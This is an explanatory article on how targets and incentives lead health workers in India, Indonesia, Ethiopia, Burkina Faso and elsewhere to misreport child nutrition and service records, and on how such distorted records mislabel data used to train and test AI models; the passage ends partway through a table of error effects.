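# How performance targets distort health records, and what that does to the AI models trained and tested on them

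## How a child's measurement becomes a target, an official record and training data

Public health and nutrition programmes in many low- and middle-income countries rely on records that their frontline workers keep. A worker weighs a child, hands over a food ration, and enters both in a register or a phone app. Her superiors then use those entries to judge her, and often her whole district. A target is a level of a recorded indicator that is tied to pay, rank, praise or punishment, so it gives the person who keeps the record a stake in the number. Studies in India, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and Indonesia have found records that are false or far from independent measurements. Researchers disagree about how much of this is manipulation, meaning that workers deliberately recorded something other than what they measured or did, and how much is honest error. The answer now also matters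 to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who train models on such records and use the same records to test them.

Suppose a 24-month-old boy is brought to an Anganwadi centre, the village or neighbourhood centre where the Indian government provides meals, preschool teaching and growth checks. The worker who runs the centre weighs him at 9.6 kg and enters the figure in Poshan Tracker, a government app. The app compares it with an international growth standard and classifies the boy as underweight. That adds one to the count of underweight children on a dashboard that district, state and national officials read. The measurement also adds one to the number of children the worker has measured this month, and part of her pay depends on that number. A developer might later train a model on the whole district's records to predict which children will become underweight. The boy's age, sex,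 earlier weights and rations would be inputs. The recorded category "underweight" would be the label, meaning the outcome the model learns to predict and is scored against.

If the worker had written 9.8 kg, the app would have classified the boy as normal, the district's underweight rate would be slightly lower, and the training set would label him normal instead of underweight. A model that correctly recognised from his history that he was underweight would be marked wrong in the test.

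### Z-scores and the line at −2

A weight in kilograms means little without the child's age and sex, so programmes convert it to a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the child is above or below the median of a healthy reference population. A child with a z-score below −2 counts as underweight on weight-for-age, stunted on height-for-age and wasted on weight-for-height. In a population that matched the reference, a little over 2% of children would fall below −2 on any one measure, so the cut-off always includes some small but healthy children. Rates several times that point to undernutrition.

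The World Health Organization's field table *Weight-for-age BOYS* gives a median weight of 12.2 kg for a boy of 24 months. A z-score of −2, the cut-off for underweight, falls at 9.7 kg, and −3 falls at 8.6 kg. These two weights are 1.1 kg apart, so near the cut-off 100 g is about 0.09 of a standard deviation. A boy who weighs 9.6 kg has a z-score of about −2.1 and counts as underweight, but an entry of 9.8 kg would raise his z-score to about −1.9 and take him out of the count. Adding the same 200 g to a boy at the median leaves the underweight rate unchanged. The effect of a careless or false entry on the official rate therefore depends on how close the child's weight is to the cut-off. Anyone who wanted to lower the rate with the least visible alteration would only need to change the records of children just under the cut-off.

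The underweight cut-off also depends on age. For boys, it rises from 9.7 kg at 24 months to 9.8 kg at 25 months and 10.0 kg at 26 months, so a birth date that is wrong by two months can shift it by 300 g. A boy who weighs 9.8 kg at 24 months is above the cut-off, but if a worker skips the next two monthly weighings and re-enters the old figure, he is recorded as underweight at 26 months. Copying old weights makes growing children look worse nourished than they are, while raising recorded weights to just above the cut-off makes children look better nourished. One dataset can contain both errors, and even if they cancelled out in the district's underweight rate, individual children would still be labelled wrongly.

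### Poshan Tracker

India's Ministry of Women and Child Development released Poshan Tracker in March 2021. Jaacks, Awasthi and Kalra (2024), in *India's Poshan Tracker*, describe it as the world's largest phone-based nutrition surveillance system, with more than 1.39 million centres. By May 2026 it had 89.3 million registered beneficiaries, according to *Poshan Tracker* (2026), published by the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau. Workers had recorded growth measurements for more than 63 million children aged five and under, nearly 94% of those registered.

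Delhi workers told BOOM, an Indian news site, that in 2023 they entered attendance, food distribution and teaching every day and each child's height and weight every month. They updated a malnourished child's measurements weekly, so recording a child as malnourished also meant more work. One of them kept about 16 paper registers alongside the app. The software calculates the z-scores, so workers don't have to use a fiddly table, but it relies on the weight, height and birth date that someone typed in. Entries then go up through the worker's supervisor and the block and district offices to the state and the ministry. The ministry's slides, *Poshan Tracker* (2024), list monthly performance dashboards and heat maps for these officials, and mention fortnightly review meetings with the states during the rollout.

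The Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Guidelines for Performance Incentives under POSHAN Abhiyaan* (2021), written for the national nutrition mission that the app serves, offered a worker an extra 500 rupees a month if she measured at least 80% of the children under six and completed at least 60% of her scheduled home visits. Her helper earned 250 rupees if the centre opened on at least 21 days. At the end of each month, the app was to list those who qualified, and a supervisor or block officer would sign the list to release the payment. The ministry's *Poshan Abhiyaan* page lists newer incentive guidelines from June and September 2022, so the exact conditions of 2021 may no longer hold. The amounts seem to be unchanged, since a later ministerial statement, which New Kerala reported, gives the same 500 and 250 rupees for growth measurement, home visits and the opening of centres.

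These payments reward coverage, so they give a worker a reason to enter a weight for every child. She earns the same 500 rupees whether the children are thin or well fed, so the scheme by itself gives her no reason to enter healthier weights. That pressure comes from higher up. The *Poshan Tracker* slides set out national targets of reducing stunting and underweight by 2% a year each, and list as a benefit that officials can now measure the performance of each "service provider". Weights that workers invent to reach 80% coverage add errors in both directions to a model's labels, whereas pressure for good results biases the labels towards healthy.

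Workers describe a less orderly system than the one in the guidelines. One told IDR, an Indian magazine on development, that her salary was 5,500 rupees and that incentives for the app raised it to between 7,000 and 9,000, a far bigger increase than the central bonus alone would provide. Nobody could explain to her how officials calculated the amount. Another told BOOM about a government notice that 20 days of her January data were missing. She had to submit screenshots to prove that she had worked, or lose her incentive for those days.

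Jaacks and colleagues calculated that the share of registered children with a recorded height and weight rose from 45% in July 2022 to 94% in September 2023. They allowed that some of the increase could reflect better reporting. It could also include entries made without weighing the child, and the dashboard totals don't show how much of the increase came from each.

### e-PPGBM

Indonesia's system, e-PPGBM (electronic recording and reporting of community-based nutrition), divides the work among more people. The Ministry of Health took it nationwide in 2019. Once a month, volunteers weigh and measure children at a posyandu, a community-run health post, and write the results on paper. A nutrition officer at the puskesmas, the local public health centre, checks the sheets and types the results into the system.

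The fullest description of this process in practice is UN Global Pulse's *Assessing the Implementation of Indonesia’s National Nutrition Information System (e-PPGBM)*. The United Nations innovation lab surveyed 1,474 puskesmas officers and 203 district and provincial officials, a sample not designed to be nationally representative. Most volunteers had no clear standard for weighing, measuring or recording the results. Nutrition officers had to supply data for 23 indicators, several of which belonged to other units of the health centre. The schedule the lab drew up for them puts data entry at night, as overtime. One officer was responsible for around 50 posyandu.

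District offices monitor how much each puskesmas has entered, and provincial offices monitor the districts. When UN Global Pulse asked what came up most in evaluation meetings, 94% of the puskesmas officers, 93% of the district officers and all of the provincial officers named the coverage of data entry. Higher offices also look at the results. UN Global Pulse's sketch of a provincial officer's tasks, for example, includes calling a city to ask why stunting cases have gone up.

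In India, the woman who weighs the child also types the number and earns the bonus. In Indonesia, a wrong figure can come from a volunteer misreading the scale, or from an officer misreading the handwriting or filling a gap before the monthly deadline, and the finished record looks the same in each case.

### Programme records and household surveys

Both systems produce administrative data, the records that a programme's own staff create while doing their jobs. A household survey sends separate teams, with their own equipment, to a random sample of homes, including those of children who never attend a centre. The surveyors' pay does not normally depend on how many of the district's children are thin.

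The two sources also cover different children. In India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, only 56% of the sampled children had been to an Anganwadi centre for a measurement in the previous year, according to Jaacks and colleagues. The survey teams used digital scales, while most centres had spring scales. Both apps do differ from their national surveys, with Poshan Tracker mostly showing less underweight and wasting, but some difference would remain even if the centres recorded every measurement honestly.

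Governments keep both because neither can replace the other. National surveys take place years apart and produce rates for a state or district, so a worker cannot use them to decide which child to visit this week.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about the evaluation of social programmes, argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve, which officers could raise by not recording complaints until they had solved them.

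Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, the British economist Charles Goodhart (1997) recalled that it began as a joking footnote for a 1975 conference. He had noticed that statistical formulas for the demand for money broke down worst for whichever definition of money a central bank had chosen as its indicator. In the version Steele (1999) gives in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control the outcome.

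Goodhart's remark applies more directly to models than Campbell's, because it concerns a correlation rather than people's reasons to shade a number. A trained model is a large set of correlations, and it is useful here only if recorded weight still tracks real weight. Once a target weakens that link, the change may not be detectable from the records alone. Neither law predicts how large the damage will be in a given programme. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and Goodhart called his law a quip.

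### Three uses of a model

A predictive model could take a child's history and estimate the probability that he will be underweight in, say, three months, so that the worker can visit before it happens. The features that the Press Information Bureau listed in July 2026 include no predictive model, only a calculator that classifies a child's present status by the WHO standards. In e-PPGBM, a bell icon flags children who already need help. UN Global Pulse found that officers rarely used it, partly because it duplicated another menu and gave no advice on what to do next. The lab proposed a tool that would recommend follow-up actions. The calculator and the icon both sort children by measurements already on file, without forecasting. Models that forecast from routine health records do exist outside these two apps, in research studies and in some working programmes.

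A model could also be used to set targets or rank performance, for instance by estimating what underweight rate a district should have reached given its poverty, or which workers have fallen short. India does this today with fixed rules, such as the 80% and 60% thresholds of 2021, and with dashboards that people read. The *Poshan Tracker* slides listed a Nutrition Index for monitoring states and districts among future plans. Such an index is a formula that officials choose. A learned model that sets targets appears in neither the slides nor the Press Information Bureau's account, and it should be considered hypothetical for both countries' systems. It would measure performance against past records, including those that made results look better than they were.

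Models could also check workers' entries for signs that a number is wrong or invented, such as a dozen children with the same weight. Simple versions of this are in use. The e-PPGBM system lists outliers, and an officer who sees a sudden jump has to verify it with the volunteers, the parents or the village office. UN Global Pulse proposed an alert for anomalies in the data. In Poshan Tracker, the automated checks that the Press Information Bureau describes use face recognition and Aadhaar, India's national identity number, to help confirm that the right person received the food, but they don't test the child's recorded weight.

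## The view that targets lead frontline workers to falsify records

One explanation for false records is that workers keep the figures by which their managers judge them. A worker can change an entry in seconds, but improving the result behind it takes months and is partly out of her hands. A midwife cannot make women come to the clinic to give birth, and an Anganwadi worker does not control what a child eats at home. If nobody compares the entry with the patient, and her superior also looks better when the number is good, a worker can lose praise, pay or even her job by reporting honestly and faces no penalty for lying. On this view, falsification is a routine way of coping with such a system, even for people who dislike lying.

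### How the pressure reaches the person with the register

Estifanos, Gezahegn and colleagues interviewed 45 people for *The false reporter will get a praise and the one who reported* (2022). The interviews took place in July and August 2018 in Amhara and Oromia, Ethiopia's two most populous regions. Most of the interviewees worked in two hospitals, four health centres and the village health posts attached to them. About half were midwives, nurses or the health extension workers who staff the posts. The rest included managers and the technicians who compile the monthly figures.

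The number of deliveries mattered most. One midwife said that when a facility had 11, managers pushed staff to record 21. The health centre's manager and district officials shouted at another midwife who had reported eight in a month, and spoke of "some political problem". This was a serious remark because, as Estifanos and colleagues note, the government at the time silenced discussion of politically sensitive subjects.

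Rewards also encouraged false reporting. In one place, whoever handled the most deliveries could attend a summer course, so staff recorded home births as clinic births. Hospitals that wanted an upgrade had to show high patient numbers. One interviewee knew of a midwife who quarrelled with the head of the district health office over an order to raise the figures, while a colleague took money and complied. A health extension worker gave the example of two people who each complete two tasks out of ten. One reports eight and is praised, and the other reports two and is called inefficient.

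This kind of pressure can exist without anyone senior asking workers to lie. In *Understanding reasons for and strategic responses to administrative health data misreporting*, Meghani, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) studied an Indian state that had ranked its districts every month on health indicators since the mid-2010s. The researchers left the state unnamed to protect their sources. In 2018 and 2019 they interviewed 48 people in 16 districts from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, and 35 officials at higher levels. They also sat in on 14 district meetings.

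The ranking policy set no reward or punishment, but superiors put pressure on staff over low ranks by threatening to hold back salaries, delaying leave or demanding written explanations. The researchers saw such tactics in meetings, and officials who used them confirmed it. District staff all agreed that the district magistrate, the most senior local administrator, would never suggest changing the data. But the magistrate would scold a health official about a weak indicator, and before the next meeting that official would tell junior staff to "increase the reporting".

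The juniors had little protection, because their jobs depended on the goodwill of the same health officials. Some still refused to alter data. One told a superior that data staff compile data and don't generate it, and others would not submit altered figures to the state's web portal. But a colleague who resisted pressure to inflate doctors' attendance and kept reporting the true figures eventually resigned because of the hostility this provoked. Staff also saw other districts rise sharply in the ranking within a month, assumed that those districts had altered their data, and felt justified in doing the same. A ranking can spread falsification in this way even if some of the rises were genuine.

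### Four ways to alter the figures

The district staff described four kinds of manipulation, which would do different kinds of harm to a dataset.

Over-reporting was common for the indicators that counted towards the ranking or carried a payment. Staff might count 45 days of services but divide by a denominator meant for 30, which raises the rate by half without inventing any patients. Before one kind of review meeting, a data officer's superiors asked the officer to report more incentive payments to village health workers but keep the number of hospital births, the denominator, the same. Health workers who had vaccinated four children would write 14 and say they would vaccinate the other ten on the next visit. Only the month would be wrong if they did so, but otherwise the records would show ten unvaccinated children as vaccinated, and a model trained on those records would learn from ten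 false labels.

Staff under-reported events that reflected badly on them, above all the deaths of mothers and newborns, because a reported death could bring an investigation. One of the few counts comes from a health extension worker in the Ethiopian interviews, who said that one cluster of facilities had 11 newborn deaths in six months and reported six. If that is right, a model trained on those records to predict newborn deaths would be missing nearly half of them. In another Ethiopian account, midwives recorded a newborn's death as a stillbirth to avoid being blamed for poor care, which left the death in the data under the wrong label.

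The third kind is retrofitting, in which staff work out the figures they report from the inventory. They compare the stock of contraceptive pills at the start and end of the month, and report the difference as pills handed out. The total then matches the inventory, so automated checks for inconsistent totals would not flag it, although the health workers' registers may not show who received the pills. A worker might do this just to save time, so retrofitting is weaker evidence about targets than the other three.

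Hiding means leaving a poor indicator out of the slides for a meeting. The database may still hold the correct figure, in which case a developer who downloads it gets better information than the magistrate did.

The state had tried to prevent this with data validation committees in districts and blocks, automatic error checks, audits and supervisory visits. Its dashboard also tracked data quality by counting missing values and outliers. Neither measure shows whether an entry is true, and a worker who fills every blank with a plausible number does well on both. District staff described some of the supervisory visits as "tea-visits" and said nobody asked about the quality of data that showed good performance.

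### Watching staff fill the registers

Interviews depend on what people are willing to admit. *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing* (Turcotte-Tremblay, Gali Gali and Ridde, 2020) combined them with observation. The study covered six rural clinics in Burkina Faso under performance-based financing, a scheme with World Bank funding that paid clinics a fee for each of 23 kinds of service, plus bonuses for quality. Turcotte-Tremblay spent a week at two of the clinics in 2015 and lived for two weeks at each of the other four in early 2016. The team recorded 258 observation sessions and 101 interviews.

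Staff in all six clinics openly falsified registers. Midwives plot the progress of labour on a chart called a partograph so that they notice problems in time. One birth attendant filled in several at home, including one for a birth that took place while she was at a wedding in another city. In every clinic, staff also filled in children's growth curves after the fact, often with approximate or invented information, which made the curves of little use for spotting children who were losing weight. Clinics reported the maximum number of household visits that the scheme would pay for, but the researchers did not see any visit carried out properly.

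Strict scoring gave staff a reason to falsify records even for some care that patients had really received. One midwife submitted 30 partographs to the first audit and scored zero on all of them, because she had measured blood pressure every two hours and the auditors wanted every four. She had scored 100% ever since, and the researchers repeatedly saw her falsify the charts. At another clinic, women who could not read sometimes came a few days early for a monthly check. If sent home, they might never have come back, so staff saw them and wrote down a date that met the rule.

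Every month, one of the scheme's auditors counted the services in a clinic's registers and compared the result with the clinic's own total. Since staff wrote false consultations directly into the registers, both counts included them and the totals agreed, apart from arithmetic errors. The comparison therefore could not show whether the patients had come. Testing a model against such a register has the same weakness, because a high score may only mean that the model reproduces what staff wrote.

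Auditors looked for suspicious signs, such as a whole page in the same ink, and staff learned to avoid leaving them. District managers, some of whom also acted as auditors, received payments that depended partly on their clinics' scores. In 28 months, no district team reported a fraud and nobody was sanctioned for false data.

The researchers could not measure how much of the falsification the payments caused, because they did not observe clinics outside the scheme in the same way. Some falsification had gone on before the scheme, and some that they saw had nothing to do with it. But they give good reasons for linking falsification to the payments. Staff talked about the payments while they altered the registers, and did much of this work just before audits. Some of the falsified registers existed only because of the scheme. In others, staff filled blanks with invented entries after auditors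 complained about them.

### Bias follows the incentive

If workers alter records in response to incentives, the direction of the error should depend on the incentive. Malnutrition is a good test because recording a child as malnourished brings in money in some programmes and only creates work in others.

In Burkina Faso, the scheme paid clinics for treating severe malnutrition. At one clinic, an observer watched a midwife enter data for about ten absent children in the registers for moderate and severe malnutrition. She didn't have their health booklets either. Some may have been real patients who had missed an appointment, since staff at this clinic also filled in expected visits for people who never came. If so, the entries exaggerated how much treatment the clinic gave, but not how many children were malnourished. The head nurse's advice there was less ambiguous. The nurse encouraged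 the midwife to treat children as severely malnourished regardless of her own clinical assessment, citing the payments as the reason.

Reporters found the reverse in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Down To Earth's *The curious case of missing children at anganwadis* dates from about 2016, well before Poshan Tracker, so it describes paper registers and older rules. The magazine visited at least 20 Anganwadi centres in two districts. When asked how many malnourished children they had on their books, workers tended to answer "two". In one village where a worker said this, volunteers checked about 40 children and found eight who were malnourished. In another, the centre listed none, but volunteers from a local charity weighed 32 children and found five who were severely malnourished. In a third, they found 11 severe cases among 45 children, while the register showed two.

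One girl missing from her centre's list was two and a half years old and weighed about 4 kg, less than half the WHO's 8.6 kg threshold for severe underweight in a two-year-old boy. A misread scale would not explain why the centre overlooked her, but the worker may never have weighed her.

A charity worker in the area explained why centres might prefer short lists. A severely malnourished child was entitled to an extra meal, and the centre's worker would come under pressure to take the child to a rehabilitation centre. Officials might also ask why a child who was supposedly eating at the centre every day was starving. The weekly updates that Delhi workers had to enter for malnourished children gave them a weaker form of the same incentive. The Madhya Pradesh evidence is limited because the villages were not a random sample and the accounts of the workers' motives come from people who watched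 them. The one worker the magazine asked to explain a missing name blamed a sudden rise in temperature.

More recently, Ganesh Rao and Parul Agarwal of the Centre for Effective Governance of Indian States, a policy organisation, reported in IDR that frontline staff had admitted to misreporting to avoid a reprimand or the extra work that follows a poor result. They also looked at growth measurements of children under five in a medium-sized state and found that more than a third of the recorded weights were less than 1 kg above the cut-off for wasting. When a child falls below that cut-off, the worker takes on extra duties and may have to refer the child to a hospital.

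They call this suspicious, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 1 kg is roughly one standard deviation for a two-year-old. In a population where many children are thin, a large share would fall within that distance of the cut-off even if every worker weighed every child correctly. A sharper test would compare the number of children just below the cut-off with the number just above it. The counts should change smoothly across the cut-off if the weights are accurate, whereas workers who raise recorded weights to get children over it would leave too few just below and too many just above.

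The rule that bias follows the incentive can also be too easy to satisfy, because most jobs contain several incentives and someone can usually find one afterwards that fits the error. In the Indian state that ranked its districts, for example, a sudden rise to the top could attract suspicion, and one data officer said that the district's chief medical officer was happy with a place in the middle. To test the rule properly, researchers have to know beforehand which entries carry a reward, and then find the distortion only in those entries.

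### From accounts to counts

A fair objection to this view is that interviews can show that falsification happens but not how common it is. The Ethiopian interviewers told people that facilities can have many reasons to exaggerate their performance and then asked about their experiences of it, so their question implied that exaggeration happens. Most interviewees denied any falsification at their current workplace. Much of what they described had happened elsewhere, and they knew some of it only from colleagues, so several people could have been repeating the same few stories.

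The denials are not very reliable either. The one person who admitted to falsifying data asked the interviewer to switch off the recorder first. All the facilities were in a quality-improvement programme that included data checks, and many interviewees said the programme had put an end to false reporting. That may be true, or they may have said it because the researchers had come to study the programme. The study could therefore overstate or understate the problem. None of the three studies gives a percentage that a developer could use as an error rate. One of the other two chose its interviewees for their jobs, and the other covered six clinics.

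These studies give much stronger evidence of why and how workers falsify records. In India, some of the officials who applied the pressure described it themselves, and in Burkina Faso a researcher was in the room. The studies make it hard to argue that false records come only from bad scales and poor training.

To estimate how many records are false, researchers need something to compare them with. They can go back to the people concerned, as auditors in Pakistan did to check health workers' household visits, or look for traces that falsification leaves in a large dataset. *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) looked for such traces in the records of about ten million births in German hospitals between 1996 and 2010. From 2003, the hospitals' payment for newborn care depended partly on birth weight, and the amount jumped at eight thresholds. By 2010, a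 baby recorded at 1,490 g brought in about 13,500 euros more than one recorded at 1,510 g.

In 2008, staff recorded 742 babies at 1,480–1,499 g and only 65 at 1,500–1,519 g. Babies' true weights don't drop that sharply from one range to the next. The researchers then looked at weights where the payment stayed the same, such as 1,100 g and 1,700 g, and found no comparable change after 2003. They also found none among stillborn babies, whose weight did not affect what a hospital earned. They estimate that between 2003 and 2010, staff recorded about 12,000 babies as below a payment threshold when their true weight was above it, which earned hospitals about 114 million euros.

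This meets the demand for incentives that researchers can identify in advance. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, since errors from a poor scale or a tired midwife would not cluster at the profitable weights. Even before payment depended on birth weight, hospitals seem to have recorded some babies as below 1,000 g or 1,500 g when they weighed slightly more. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that hospitals may have wanted to report more very small babies, or better survival among them, so reputation may have been enough of an incentive. Shigeoka and Fushimi (2014) found in *Supplier-induced Demand for Newborn Treatment* that Japanese hospitals manipulated birth weights more often after a payment reform made intensive care relatively more profitable. A baby's recorded weight largely determined how long it could stay in intensive care.

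German and Japanese hospital staff work in very different conditions from an Anganwadi worker, and far more money was at stake than her 500 rupees a month. The studies show that trained professionals will alter a weight when a threshold makes it worthwhile, but an error rate from Germany cannot be used as an estimate for India.

*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) compared official statistics with household surveys in several African countries and found that national figures also systematically exaggerated progress. In one case, an aid programme rewarded governments for the vaccination rates they reported. In another, school enrolment figures diverged from the surveys after governments replaced fees with a grant for each pupil. Here the schools misled the governments, because each extra child on the roll now brought in money. Gaps between records and surveys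 can also have innocent causes, so the timing of these changes is stronger evidence of misreporting than the gaps alone.

### A randomised test in Telangana

An experiment can separate the effect of scoring people from everything else that makes records wrong. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Monitoring Bureaucrat Performance* (Arun, Brownstone and colleagues, draft of April 2023) describes one on panchayat secretaries in the Indian state of Telangana. These secretaries run the day-to-day business of village councils. They organise street cleaning, maintain streetlights, plant trees and register births and deaths. They are general officials, not health workers, but like Anganwadi workers they enter the data on their own performance in a government app.

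From December 2020, the state required every secretary to use the app. The researchers turned the app reports into a monthly score out of 100, with 40 points for sanitation. They randomly chose 405 of the state's 539 mandals, the groups of villages that share a supervisor, to receive scorecards. Secretaries there, about 75% of the total, saw their score, their weak areas, their approximate rank in the district and the names of the district's top 20 secretaries. Secretaries in the other 134 mandals filed the same reports but saw no score. The researchers assigned whole mandals because secretaries in the same mandal meet often and would have discussed their scores.

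Secretaries with scorecards reported scores that rose by about 0.77 points relative to the others, or 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations. The average score was 74. Their supervisors, who inspected the villages, did not report any improvement. Neither did the visitors sent by the state, many of them retired officials, who inspected fewer villages. In phone surveys, residents were no more satisfied overall, but their ratings rose for services that carried many points in the score and fell for those that carried few. Some secretaries may therefore have shifted their effort to the services worth more points.

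#### How the researchers measured misreporting

The supervisors had their own inspection app, which asked about many of the same things as the secretaries' app, so the researchers could compare two reports on the same village. They used only items that a supervisor could check on a visit. A supervisor can see whether a road is clean, for example, but not how many times the secretary had it swept that month. These items made up 52 of the 100 points, but an item counted only if both people had filled it in, which reduced the average to 34 points.

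Score inflation was the secretary's points minus the supervisor's, as a percentage of the points they could compare. If a village has 34 such points, and the secretary claims 27 where the supervisor gives 24, the inflation is 3 out of 34, or about 9%. The researchers also counted how often the gap exceeded 25%, which in this village would mean more than 8.5 points. A gap that large is less likely to come from two people judging the same drain differently.

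The scorecards raised average inflation by 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points, compared with a whole-sample average of 3.7%. The share of reports with a gap above 25% rose by about 2.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 12.4%. Random assignment should have spread harsher supervisors across both groups, so harshness could explain the result only if supervisors became stricter specifically where secretaries received scorecards.

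#### Why the effect is small, and how certain it is

Secretaries in both groups already had reasons to look good. They knew they were reporting to their employer, and most were on probation and hoping for a permanent post. Some were inflating their reports before the first scorecard. The 1.5 points are therefore only the effect of adding a scorecard to those incentives, not the difference between having targets and having none.

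It was also a mild addition, since no pay depended on the score. The formula was in a separate document, so some secretaries didn't immediately realise that the score came from their own entries. The first scorecard appeared in late June 2021, and a change of leadership in the department interrupted the project in October. *Seeking the Truth* (Brownstone, 2021), the trial's public registration, described later stages in which secretaries would learn that inspections would test their reports and that large deviations would bring a penalty. The leadership change disrupted those plans, so the draft has no evidence on whether such a threat would have made the reports more honest.

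The supervisors may also have been too lenient. In April 2021, before there were any scorecards, average inflation was below 1% when measured against the supervisors' figures and 11% to 15% when measured against the state visitors' figures, although the visitors could check far fewer items. If supervisors tended to go along with what their secretaries claimed, the experiment would have missed some of the misreporting.

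The statistical evidence for misreporting is uncertain. The central estimate of 1.46 points has a standard error of 0.78, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, and the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from almost nothing to about 3 points. The flat inspection scores are not conclusive by themselves either. According to Brownstone's registration, the trial could reliably detect a change of 0.13 standard deviations in its main outcome, the score from outside inspections. That is nearly twice the rise in the secretaries' own scores, so the trial could have missed a real improvement as large as the one they reported. The case for misreporting therefore depends mainly on the direct comparison between secretaries and supervisors. The registration does not list that comparison among its main or secondary outcomes, which is another reason to want a second experiment.

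The average also combines secretaries who reacted very differently. The researchers used machine learning to sort secretaries by their predicted response to the scorecards. Those predicted to improve most in their supervisors' judgment tended to have the smallest predicted increases in inflation. Some secretaries seem to have improved their work, while others inflated their reports.

Secretaries with low scores were the most likely to inflate their reports. The draft estimates that a scorecard added about 4 percentage points of inflation for a secretary who had scored 60 the month before, and about 1.5 for one who had scored 80. This result is statistically stronger than the average effect across all secretaries, but it is one of several subgroup comparisons. The errors were therefore concentrated in villages that had just done badly, and made them look as if they were recovering. A model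 trained on the secretaries' reports would learn to predict that recovery and might direct help away from the villages that needed it.

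## The view that error, coverage and workload explain most of the gap

Many officials and researchers explain wrong records without assuming that anyone lied. Small children are hard to measure, the equipment is often poor, and the people who use it have little training and too many other duties. Some children are never brought in to be weighed. If these problems account for most of the gap between records and surveys, governments should spend more on training, scales and staff, and threatening workers would achieve little.

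*Addressing Stunting Data Disparity Through the Optimization of the "SiCantik" Application Ecosystem* (Mamu, 2026) makes this case for North Gorontalo, a district in Indonesia. Villages there accept almost anyone who volunteers, and many volunteers leave when they find a paid job. On a measuring day, one person may have to register the children, weigh them and write down the results. The standard equipment is heavy and awkward to assemble, so some volunteers use cloth tapes or an old-fashioned steelyard, which the government forbids for official reports. Villages also have no budget to calibrate the standard equipment. When the e-PPGBM server has problems, people rush to enter the data just to finish the job. Mamu, an official in the district government, worked from documents and did not remeasure any children, so the article lists plausible causes without showing how much each contributes.

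Reviews of other countries' data often reach a similar conclusion. *Quality of routine health and nutrition data in Ethiopia* (Zerfu, Genye and Tareke, 2025) examined 25 studies and attributed defects in the data largely to shortages of staff, training and resources.

Faulty scales and tired workers make individual records inaccurate. A gap between two national rates is harder to explain this way, because the errors would have to be mostly in the same direction across millions of children.

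### How far the records are from the surveys

When Jaacks and colleagues compared Poshan Tracker with a survey, the latest available round was from 2019–21, so some of the difference could have been real change since then. A newer round removes most of that doubt, because its fieldwork ran from May 2023 to December 2024 and the tracker has figures for September 2023. The table combines that round, *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-6), 2023-24* (2026), which the International Institute for Population Sciences (IIPS) ran for India's health ministry, with tracker figures that the government has given to Parliament or published on its dashboard.

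| Source and period | Stunted | Underweight | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFHS-5 survey, 2019–21 | 35.5% | 32.1% | 19.3% |
| Poshan Tracker, September 2023 | 39% | 18% | 6% |
| NFHS-6 survey, 2023–24 | 29.3% | 31.8% | 19.0% |
| Poshan Tracker, June 2025 | 37.1% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Poshan Tracker, October 2025 | 33.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Poshan Tracker, June 2026 | 29.0% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| Poshan Tracker, August 2026 | 28% | 11% | 3% |

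In September 2023, the tracker's stunting rate was about 10 percentage points higher than the survey's, while its underweight rate was 14 points lower and its wasting rate 13 points lower. The tracker's stunting and underweight figures for that month include five-year-olds, whom the survey leaves out, but one extra year of age is unlikely to produce differences of this size. The survey results are provisional. In June, Chatterjee (2026), in *India's Child Health*, called for the release of the full report and the child-level data, which researchers need to limit the comparison to children who had been to a centre. Surveys also contain measurement errors, which Dwivedi, Jana and colleagues (2026) assessed for the two previous rounds in *Quality of Anthropometric Data for Child Nutrition Monitoring in India*.

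*India's Rank in Global Hunger Index* (2026), a written answer to Parliament from the Ministry of Women and Child Development, lists the tracker's June 2026 figures directly below the NFHS-6 figures in one table, as if they came from the next round of the same survey. The stunting rates are now within half a percentage point of each other, but the tracker's underweight rate is about a third of the survey's, and its wasting rate is less than a sixth.

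Winda, Kusumawardhana and colleagues, in *Kajian Identifikasi Potensi Korupsi pada Program Penanganan Stunting (Tengkes)*, a study by Indonesia's anti-corruption commission, give the country's 2022 stunting rate as 7.7% in e-PPGBM and 21.6% in the national survey. The government used the survey to divide its 2023 budget for supplementary food among districts, but health centres chose the recipients from e-PPGBM, because only e-PPGBM has names and addresses. A stunted child recorded there as normal can therefore miss out on food that her district has the money to buy. The commission found that 78 of 389 districts had more money for young children's food than the children on their lists needed.

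Single districts show the same gap. North Gorontalo had a stunting rate of 30.5% in the 2023 survey and 12.1% in its 2024 records. Rates recorded by the district's health centres ranged from 2.1% to 28.2%, and the lowest is slightly below the 2.3% expected in the healthy reference population.

### What each kind of error does to the three rates

Random errors cancel out in the average, but they change the share of children recorded below a cut-off. Suppose the true height-for-age z-scores have a mean of −1.3 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so that 26% of children fall below −2. If each measurement is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about 1.5 cm for a two-year-old, the recorded scores have a standard deviation of √(1.1² + 0.5²), or about 1.21. The mean stays at −1.3, but 28% of children are now recorded below −2, because more children are just above the cut-off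 than just below it, so more cross it downwards than upwards. The share recorded below −3, the severely stunted, rises from 6% to 8%.

An error of that size is realistic. In *Precision of Measurements Performed by a Cadre of Anthropometrists*, 79 Ethiopian trainees measured 336 children after three days of training. Typical disagreement between people who measured the same child ranged from less than a millimetre in the best group to almost 3 cm in the worst.

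Random error makes a population look worse nourished than it is, so it cannot explain why a register records fewer malnourished children than a survey does. Other errors affect the three malnutrition rates differently, because each rate uses a different pair from height, weight and age.

| Error in the records | Stunting | Underweight | Wasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error in height | Higher | Unchanged | Higher |
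| Random error in weight | Unchanged | Higher | Higher |
| Heights too short | Higher | Unchanged | Lower |
| Heights too tall | Lower | Unchanged | Higher |
| Weights too heavy | Unchanged | Lower | Lower |
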